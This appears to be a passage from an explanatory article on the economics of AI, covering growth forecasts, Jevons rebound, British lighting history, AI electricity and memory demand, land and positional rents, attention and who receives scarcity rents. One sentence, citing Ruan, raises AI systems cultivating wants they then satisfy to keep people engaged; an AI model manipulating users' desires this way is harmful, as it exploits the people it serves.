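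All of this depends on robots that can do the whole job, and nearly all building sites and care homes still lack them. In the May talk, Jones used self-driving cars to warn that such changes can be slow. The American defence research agency DARPA ran a race for driverless vehicles in 2005, and more than twenty years later people still drive almost all cars. Jones also recalled that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton suggested in 2016 that hospitals stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more, because their work includes other tasks besides reading scans.

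Both examples mostly predate AI systems that can reason through a long task, so progress may be faster over the next twenty years. The obstacles also differed, because driving was hard to automate and reading scans turned out to be only part of a radiologist's job.

### What the growth models predict

Jones and Tonetti also used their model to simulate the future. In the simulations, automation helps researchers find new ideas, which lead to better machines that take over more tasks. The results depend on how much faster machines improve than people at each task. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve by 0.5 per cent a year and run two scenarios.

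| Scenario | Yearly gain of machines over people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI continues past automation | 3.6 points, as in private business | Growth reaches 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the old trend |
| The whole economy improves like computing | 9.5 points, as in the computer industry | Growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people |

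No economy can use infinite energy or land, so the model's equations no longer apply once they give infinite income. They do imply that growth keeps speeding up until something outside the model stops it.

The paper also varies the share of tasks that machines will never do. In the slow scenario, this share hardly affects growth over the next 75 years, because the economy stays far from full automation. In the fast scenario, it determines whether growth explodes within a few decades.

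These results are preliminary and quite unstable. In March the fast scenario had growth of 9.6 per cent in 2040, and by May Jones was showing 13 per cent for the same year.

The slow scenario is still more optimistic than some earlier estimates. Jones and Tonetti report that the economist Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, while Aghion and Bunel, who questioned some of his choices, estimated 0.7 points. Over ten years, these rates would add about 1 per cent and 7 per cent to productivity, respectively.

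Other critics think even the fast scenario is too slow. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, Bayesian Investor forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, expecting automation to come sooner than Jones does. An economy that grows by 2.5 per cent a year doubles in 28 years, one that grows by 13 per cent doubles in under six, and one that grows by 30 per cent doubles in less than three. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement to weak links, which economists treat as a serious constraint and AI researchers mostly don't.

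*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey, fits this diagnosis. It found that experts' forecasts differ mainly because experts disagree about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how soon it will arrive. So faster progress in AI won't settle the argument by itself. Two people can agree that a machine will soon do all office work, while one expects an economic gain of a fifth and the other a several-fold increase.

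So it matters which links are weak, and researchers have proposed at least two candidates. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) starts from an old observation in robotics that things people do without thinking, like walking over rubble or folding a sheet, are hard for machines. It assumes that some physical tasks are bottlenecks, meaning roughly that the economy can't grow without limit unless the output of those tasks does too. If computing power stays finite, people may keep this work because automating it costs too much. If computing power grows without limit, they keep it only if at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate.

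That second condition is very strong. A physical body can do a carer's work, since people do it, and nothing known to science prevents a machine from doing it too. Human labour could last for decades because robots remain expensive or clumsy, but an argument that it will last forever needs another reason, such as people preferring a human carer.

The other possible limit is checking the work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that even if AI carries out 99 per cent of all tasks, the remaining 1 per cent, human oversight, will hold growth back. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI with the full range of human abilities.) The argument is most convincing for work where mistakes are serious and hard to notice, like the wiring inside a wall, and less convincing where checking is easy, as when a robot washes the dishes.

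Jones and Tonetti list work that people seem likely to go on doing for several decades, and their first example is helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. In the version of their model where some tasks always need people, machines become so plentiful that nearly all income eventually goes to human workers. Food, energy and manufactured goods could be very cheap in such an economy, while a night carer could be very well paid. The patient could then afford the carer only with savings, a share of other people's wages, or a pension that rose as fast as the carer's pay.

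## When a good becomes cheap, where do the freed money and resources go?

Cheaper food, energy and manufactured goods could leave a patient with more money to pay a night carer, unless the patient spends the savings on more of those goods. Spending on a good is its price multiplied by the amount people use, and use normally rises when the price falls. Suppose a family spends $100 a month on a service and its price falls by 90%. The family saves $90 a month if it uses the same amount, but nothing if it uses ten times as much.

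| Use after the price cut | Monthly bill | Money left for other things |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | $10 | $90 more |
| 5 times as much | $50 | $50 more |
| 10 times as much | $100 | no change |
| 20 times as much | $200 | $100 less |

In the last row each unit costs a tenth of what it did, yet the family has less to spend on everything else. It is still better off, because it could have bought the old amount for $10 and chose to buy more. In the first row the family has an extra $90 a month. If all its neighbours do too, and they all want to live on the same street, rents there will go up. A low price alone doesn't end scarcity in either case.

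### Jevons and the demand for coal

Economists use the term "rebound" for the rise in use that follows a price cut. The British economist William Stanley Jevons described an extreme form of it in *The Coal Question* (1865), when engineers were building steam engines that needed less and less coal. Jevons thought coal use would not fall as a result, because each improvement "will only accelerate anew the consumption of coal".

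Suppose a new engine does the same work with half the coal. If factories run their engines as much as before, coal use halves. If they run them twice as much, it stays the same, and if they run them three times as much, it rises by half. Economists call the last outcome backfire.

Most of the studies reviewed in Fouquet and Pearson's *The Long Run Demand for Lighting* (2012) find rebounds too small to cause backfire, so better efficiency does reduce energy use. For lighting in homes, one review put the rebound at 5 to 20 per cent, meaning that people lose 5 to 20 per cent of the expected saving by using more light. A study of poor households in rural India in the 1990s put it at 50 to 200 per cent. The difference makes sense because a family with one dim lamp has more unmet need for light than a family with a lamp in every room.

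### Three centuries of light in Britain

Lighting is a useful test because its price fell for two centuries, and Fouquet and Pearson have traced both its price and its use from tallow candles to electricity. In 1800 the average person used 1,100 lumen-hours of light over the whole year. A wax candle gives off about 13 lumens, so that is equivalent to burning one candle for about 85 hours.

The first two columns of figures below come from their data, in pounds of the year 2000. Multiplying them gives the spending column.

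| Year | Price per million lumen-hours | Lumen-hours per person | Spending per person | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | £8,000 | 1,100 | £9 | 0.5% |
| 1850 | £2,600 | 13,000 | £34 | 2.3% |
| 1900 | £250 | 255,000 | £64 | 2.0% |
| 1950 | £18 | 3.1 million | £56 | 1.0% |
| 2000 | £2.50 | 13 million | £33 | 0.2% |

Between 1800 and 1900 the price of light fell 32-fold, but spending on it rose sevenfold. Over the next century the price fell 100-fold and spending halved, which freed some of that money.

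Fouquet and Pearson explain the change with price elasticity, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1 per cent. If it is above 1, a price cut raises total spending. They estimate that it was about 1.2 in the early nineteenth century, peaked at 1.7 in the 1860s, and stayed between about 0.4 and 0.8 from the 1910s onwards. A 10 per cent price cut raises spending by about 5 per cent at an elasticity of 1.7 and lowers it by about 5 per cent at 0.5.

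Rising incomes also increased the use of light. In the 1890s, people responded to a 10 per cent rise in income by using about 35 per cent more. Fouquet and Pearson suggest that once lighting was good enough, it made new activities possible, such as studying or working in the evening. They warn that the early data are weak and that their estimates could partly reflect their methods. The second problem affects the spending figures less, because they are calculated from only the price and the amount used.

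Much of the nineteenth-century rise in spending on lighting was a gain for people who had lived in near-darkness, though some of them waited a long time for it. Gas light was cheap to use once a house had pipes, but many households couldn't afford the pipes until companies introduced coin-operated meters in the 1890s. Poorer families used paraffin lamps from the 1860s because a lamp cost much less than a gas connection. A low marginal cost did little for people who couldn't pay the fixed cost, and the same is true of solar panels today.

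British use of light levelled off in the last quarter of the twentieth century, when the country used enough for every person to have two 60-watt bulbs burning day and night, counting streets, shops and factories. Use began to grow again when much more efficient bulbs spread in the 1990s, so the plateau may not have been permanent. If people in 2000 had still spent 2 per cent of their income on light, as in 1900, they would have spent £340 each. They actually spent £33, which left £307 for other things.

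### AI's growing use of electricity

AI currently resembles Victorian lighting more than modern lighting, because its use seems to be growing faster than its energy efficiency. The International Energy Agency estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Yet the electricity used by data centres that specialise in AI rose by 50 per cent in 2025. If both figures applied to the same work, those centres did about 15 times as much of it in 2025 as in 2024. This is a rough calculation, because the centres also train models and the typical task has changed.

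Much of the growth in energy use comes from a shift to tasks that need more energy. If people replaced every ordinary internet search with a simple AI text query, the queries would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1 per cent of what data centres use now. Making a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that coding agents used an average of 41,000 tokens per request in March 2026 and 118,000 in October. The price of a token would have had to fall by 65 per cent over those months to keep the average cost of a request the same.

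It isn't clear how much of this growth is rebound in the strict sense. The same paper tries to isolate the effect of price on tokens per request, and its estimates range from slightly more tokens when the price falls to slightly fewer. The method can't settle the question because developers send their hardest tasks to the most capable models. People may be using more AI mainly because it can do more rather than because it costs less, but either way AI is using more resources while each answer gets cheaper.

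The IEA had forecast that the world's data centres would use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. In November 2026, it raised its forecast to about 1,000 (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). The largest projects, 93 "AI factories", have a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts (Morales, 2026, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*). Running at full power all year, they would use about 440 terawatt-hours, nearly as much as all the world's data centres used in 2025.

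The 950 terawatt-hours would still be only about 3 per cent of global electricity demand in 2030, so data centres are unlikely to leave households in general short of power. The pressure is greater where they cluster and need new power stations and cables. The IEA points out that in a region with spare capacity, a new data centre can lower other customers' bills by sharing the fixed costs of the grid. Without spare capacity, somebody has to pay for the expansion.

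### Chips and phones

The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025. The IEA expected them to spend 75 per cent more in 2026, which would take the total past $700 billion. Five of these companies now invest more than the world does in producing oil and gas.

Computing capacity has grown quickly in response. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year because newer chips do this work especially well. Spending by the leading developers has grown about as fast, with Anthropic's computing bill rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

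AI data centres drive up prices for other buyers because they need huge amounts of memory, which phones and computers also use. *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025), by the market research firm IDC, reported in December that memory prices had surged because AI demand was outstripping supply. In February 2026 IDC forecast that personal computer shipments would fall by 11.3 per cent that year while revenue rose by 1.6 per cent, which implies an average price rise of about 15 per cent. It also expected smartphone shipments to fall by 12.9 per cent and the average phone price to rise by 14 per cent to a record $523, according to The Star's *Smartphone market set for biggest-ever decline in 2026 on memory price surge* (2026).

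Analysts expected makers of budget phones to pass the higher cost of parts on to their customers, according to The Star. People on low incomes buy these phones, and without one they can't use free messaging, maps or AI assistants. A family that has to pay $60 more for its phone loses part of the benefit of those free services. The loss should be temporary, since manufacturers can build more memory factories, though that takes years. The IEA expects the type of memory that AI chips need to stay scarce until at least the end of 2027.

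### Song's model of the freed money

When people spend less on a good that has become cheap, they have more to spend on other things. Some of these things, like land, are in fixed supply, so extra spending can only raise their price. Their owners then earn more scarcity rent, which is the income they get because people compete for something in fixed supply.

Song works out how much of the freed money goes to rent. People in Song's model buy three things: a good that machines make more and more cheaply, a good in fixed supply (such as land), and everything else. The economy has total resources *M*. Each unit of the cheap good uses *q* of them, so making *X* units leaves *M* − *qX* for everything else.

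Song assumes that people put a weight of β on the fixed good and γ on everything else, and divide their spending between the two in that ratio. If they consume *M* − *qX* of everything else, they must be spending β/γ times as much on the fixed good, so:

rent = (β ÷ γ) × (*M* − *qX*)

Let β equal γ, so that people spend the same on land as on everything else, and let *M* be 100.

| Resources that the cheap good absorbs (*qX*) | Everything else | Rent on land | Total income, including rent |
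|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 60 | 160 |
| 10 | 90 | 90 | 190 |
| 60 | 40 | 40 | 140 |

Total income is more than 100 because rent is income to the landowners, who then spend it. Suppose *qX* starts at 40. If it falls to 10, rent rises from 60 to 90, although the amount of land is the same. If use of the cheap good grows enough to raise *qX* to 60, rent falls to 40. Rent depends on *qX*, not on the unit price alone, so any row of the table is possible with a unit price near zero.

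Whether *qX* rises or falls depends on how quickly people lose interest in having more of the cheap good. Song describes this by how much the value of one more unit falls when use rises by 1 per cent. In a simulation, machines become 100,000 times as productive, and everything else stays the same. Song's assumptions give these prices for the fixed good:

| Fall in the value of one more unit when use rises by 1% | Price of the fixed good at the start | At the end |
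|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 3.8 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 1.8% | 2.8 | 9.9 |

In the first row, people want the cheap good so much that they spend almost everything on it and hardly compete for land. In the last row, they soon have nearly as much of it as they want, and the price of land more than triples. British lighting was closer to the first row in the nineteenth century and to the last in the twentieth. So the model supports neither the general claim that AI must raise land rents nor the opposite claim that abundance will lower them.

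Song uses synthetic numbers to illustrate the theory and has not tested it on data from any real economy. Song used AI tools extensively for the derivations and the text, and says the authors have not finished checking the proofs by hand. The rent formula is short enough for a reader to check, since it follows from how spending is divided and the fact that resources can't be used twice.

The model's assumptions matter more than its numbers. The cheap good is rival, so the model suits AI answers or factory products better than films and songs, whose main cost is the first copy. The model also assumes that sellers compete perfectly and make no profit. If a few companies charged well above cost, the savings would go to their shareholders before anyone could spend them on land. Finally, the model includes only one good in fixed supply.

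In the model, making the cheap good also uses no land. A real data centre needs a site with a large power connection, so heavy use of AI can raise rents on such sites even if it leaves people with less to spend on homes.

### Land and location

Robots could lower the cost of building the $400,000 house to $98,000, with the plot costing another $80,000. But if buyers in a popular town can still pay $400,000 and the number of plots is fixed, they may bid against each other until a plot costs $302,000. The house would be no cheaper, and whoever owned the land when building costs fell would receive the whole $222,000 saving. If the town allowed enough new homes, competition between landowners could keep plots near $80,000, and buyers would get the saving instead. In most towns, landowners and buyers would each get part of it.

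The history of house prices gives some reason to worry. In *No Price Like Home* (2017), Katharina Knoll, Moritz Schularick and Thomas Steger studied house prices in 14 rich countries from 1870 to 2012. They attribute about 80 per cent of the rise since the Second World War to higher land prices and the rest to construction costs, so cheaper construction would have done little to prevent most of it.

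Digital goods can reduce the scarcity of good locations. Someone who can work, shop and see a doctor online doesn't have to live near an office, and can choose from far more homes. The economists Arjun Ramani and Nicholas Bloom found that when millions of Americans began working from home in 2020, demand for housing in the largest cities moved from the centres to the suburbs. This made some expensive districts cheaper, but raised prices in the places people moved to. The total number of acceptable homes still went up, though digital goods can't replace living by a beach or near family.

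### Goods that depend on rank

The British economist Fred Hirsch argued in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) that economic growth can't supply everyone with what he called positional goods, such as a quiet cottage near a big city, a senior job or a degree that few people hold. People value these goods partly or wholly because others don't have them. Competing for them is like standing on tiptoe in a crowd, which gives one person a better view but is wasted effort if everyone does it.

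Suppose 5,000 students compete for 1,000 places at a famous university, and a free AI tutor raises all their scores by 10 points. The students know more, which is worth a lot, but 4,000 still miss out. Families that used to pay $2,000 for a human tutor may now spend the money on another advantage, such as moving nearer to a better school, which would raise home prices in its catchment area.

A digital good can be positional too. Registering an ordinary web address costs about $10 a year, but only one owner can hold any given address. The software company MicroStrategy sold Voice.com for $30 million in 2019. Storing the name cost almost nothing, and the buyer paid for the exclusive right to use it.

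Digital goods can also create new sources of status. A person who will never win a national chess title might be the best player in an online league of 200 people, or a respected editor of articles about medieval bridges. The number of such communities can grow without limit, so the internet may satisfy some of the wish for status that Keynes thought could be insatiable. This helps people who care about their standing in a group they have chosen much more than people who want a job that only one person can hold.

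Positional goods are an obstacle to post-scarcity in the weak sense only when they stop being luxuries and people need them to meet basic needs. For example, if employers begin to demand a degree for ordinary work, a person without one can fall behind even though everything taught in the course is free online.

### Attention

Herbert Simon, whom Anderson quoted on the "poverty of attention", used rabbits to illustrate how an abundance of one thing makes whatever it consumes scarce. Simon's neighbours had bought their daughter a male and a female rabbit. The rabbits multiplied and lettuce became scarce, just as abundant information makes attention scarce.

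Suppose a million people each listen to music for 500 hours a year, or 500 million hours in total. If they choose from 10,000 albums, each album gets an average of 50,000 hours. If AI tools help musicians make a million albums, the average falls to 500. Listeners gain from the wider choice, but most musicians lose their audience. Albums cost almost nothing to copy, but people don't have time to hear most of them, even if they are good.

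A company that decides what listeners see first can charge for access to them. A list of search results has only one top place, and a business that depends on it will pay to be there. Cheaper content increases competition for that place, so the scarcity rent goes to the owner of the list, not to the people who make the content or the listeners whose attention is being sold.

Simon also pointed out that a machine saves attention only if it takes in more information than it puts out. An AI assistant that reads 200 emails and passes on the five that matter saves attention, while one that helps every sender write ten times as many emails uses up more of it. Both uses are already common, and nobody has good figures on which effect is larger.

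*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) raises a second difficulty, arguing that AI systems can become very good at satisfying wants they helped to create. Keynes and Song both allow that people can have enough of something, but a company that earns more the longer people use its service has a reason to keep them from reaching that point.

### Work that people want a person to do

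Ruan's list of things that may stay scarce even with artificial general intelligence includes land, energy, minerals, computing equipment, attention, care, trusted institutions and positional goods. Care differs from minerals because people may want it to come from another person. A dying man may want his hand held by someone who knows what it means to die, whereas it usually doesn't matter to a buyer of copper whether a person or a machine mined it.

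If buyers would accept a machine's work, a human worker's pay can't stay far above the cost of the machine. In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo works through what happens if computing can do all economically valuable work. Wages then settle at the cost of the computing needed to replace the worker. If software can do an hour's bookkeeping for 50 cents, an hour of a person's bookkeeping is worth 50 cents. Labour's share of total income falls towards zero because computing keeps growing while the number of people hardly does.

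The result is different when people value the work because a person does it. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since the late 1990s, yet audiences still follow human tournaments and sponsors still pay the prize money. Live concerts, hand-thrown pots and sermons may turn out the same way. The supply of human hours is then fixed, like the supply of land. As other goods get cheaper, people have more money to spend on those hours, so wages for this work would go up.

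Everyone is born with some time to sell, which isn't true of land, so this kind of rent should spread more widely than land rent, though probably not evenly. Only a handful of the thousands of strong chess players earn a good living from tournaments. People who are ill, old or looking after small children may have little time to sell, and they also have the greatest need to buy other people's.

This possibility depends on tastes that may change. A patient who has always had a human nurse may insist on one, while a patient who grew up talking to machines may prefer a machine that is never tired or impatient. It also depends on customers being able to tell human work from machine work. When they can't, a cheap machine-made version can replace the human one, as it already can for much stock photography and background music.

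### Who receives the rents

When a good becomes cheap, renters and landowners can both gain even as the gap between them grows much wider. Suppose a town has 100 households that each start with $1,000 a month, for a total of $100,000 (the *M* of 100 in Song's example). Twenty households own all the land in equal shares, and the other 80 rent. Each household spends $400 a month on a manufactured good until its price falls, and then buys the same amount for $100.

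| Monthly | Renter before | Renter after | Owner before | Owner after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income other than rent | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Rent received | $0 | $0 | $3,000 | $4,500 |
| Cheap good | $400 | $100 | $400 | $100 |
| Land | $300 | $450 | $1,800 | $2,700 |
| Everything else | $300 | $450 | $1,800 | $2,700 |
| Share of the town's land | 0.5% | 0.5% | 3% | 3% |

Renters save $300 a month but pay half of it to owners in higher rent for the same homes, which leaves them $150 ahead. Owners also save $300, and their rental income rises by $1,500, counting the extra $900 they could have charged for the land they use themselves. That leaves them $900 more to spend on everything else. All 100 households earn the same apart from rent, but an owner lives on six times as much land as a renter.

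Renters' share of the land doesn't change however cheap the manufactured good becomes. Song shows that the share of land a household gets is a weighted average of its share of the resources left after buying the cheap good and its share of land ownership. If the weights are equal, a renter household with 1 per cent of the resources and no land of its own gets 0.5 per cent of the land. Its share rises only if it is given more money or more land, so making the manufactured good free doesn't raise it.

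If the town divided the rent equally, each household would receive $900 a month after the price cut. Each would use 1 per cent of the land, twice what a renter had before, and the total rent would stay at $90,000. A tax on land values with equal payments to every resident would work this way, at least while the supply of land is fixed. Hotelling wanted land-value taxes to pay for bridges and railways. Similarly, Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982. In 2025 it was $1,000 each.

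More equal ownership of land doesn't always reduce inequality. Many pensioners have low incomes but own their homes outright, while some young professionals earn a lot and rent. Dividing the pensioners' land among everyone would take away what makes up for their low incomes. In Song's simulations, equal land ownership halves inequality in access when the same people have the most money and the most land. But if differences in land had exactly offset differences in money, equal ownership creates inequality where there was none.

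AI computing power has fewer owners than land. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Since 2022, about 72 per cent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and 10 per cent in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Much of the income from this computing power goes to shareholders, including ordinary savers with pensions, but people with no savings get nothing from it directly.

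Owning a scarce machine doesn't guarantee a lasting rent. Song compares two cases. In the first, the number of chips and the demand for their output are fixed, while each chip does more and more work. The chips soon produce more than anyone needs, and in the simulation the rent falls from 64 to nearly nothing. In the second, total output reaches a limit while people still want more, and the rent rises from about 446 to 607. The present shortage of memory and power connections resembles the second case. It could turn into the first if factories and grids catch up with demand, and landowners would then keep their rents long after the owners of today's chips had lost theirs.

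Song adds that an owner can have power without earning rent. A company that controls the computers everyone relies on could refuse to serve a rival or set terms for a government, even if competition had driven its price down to cost.
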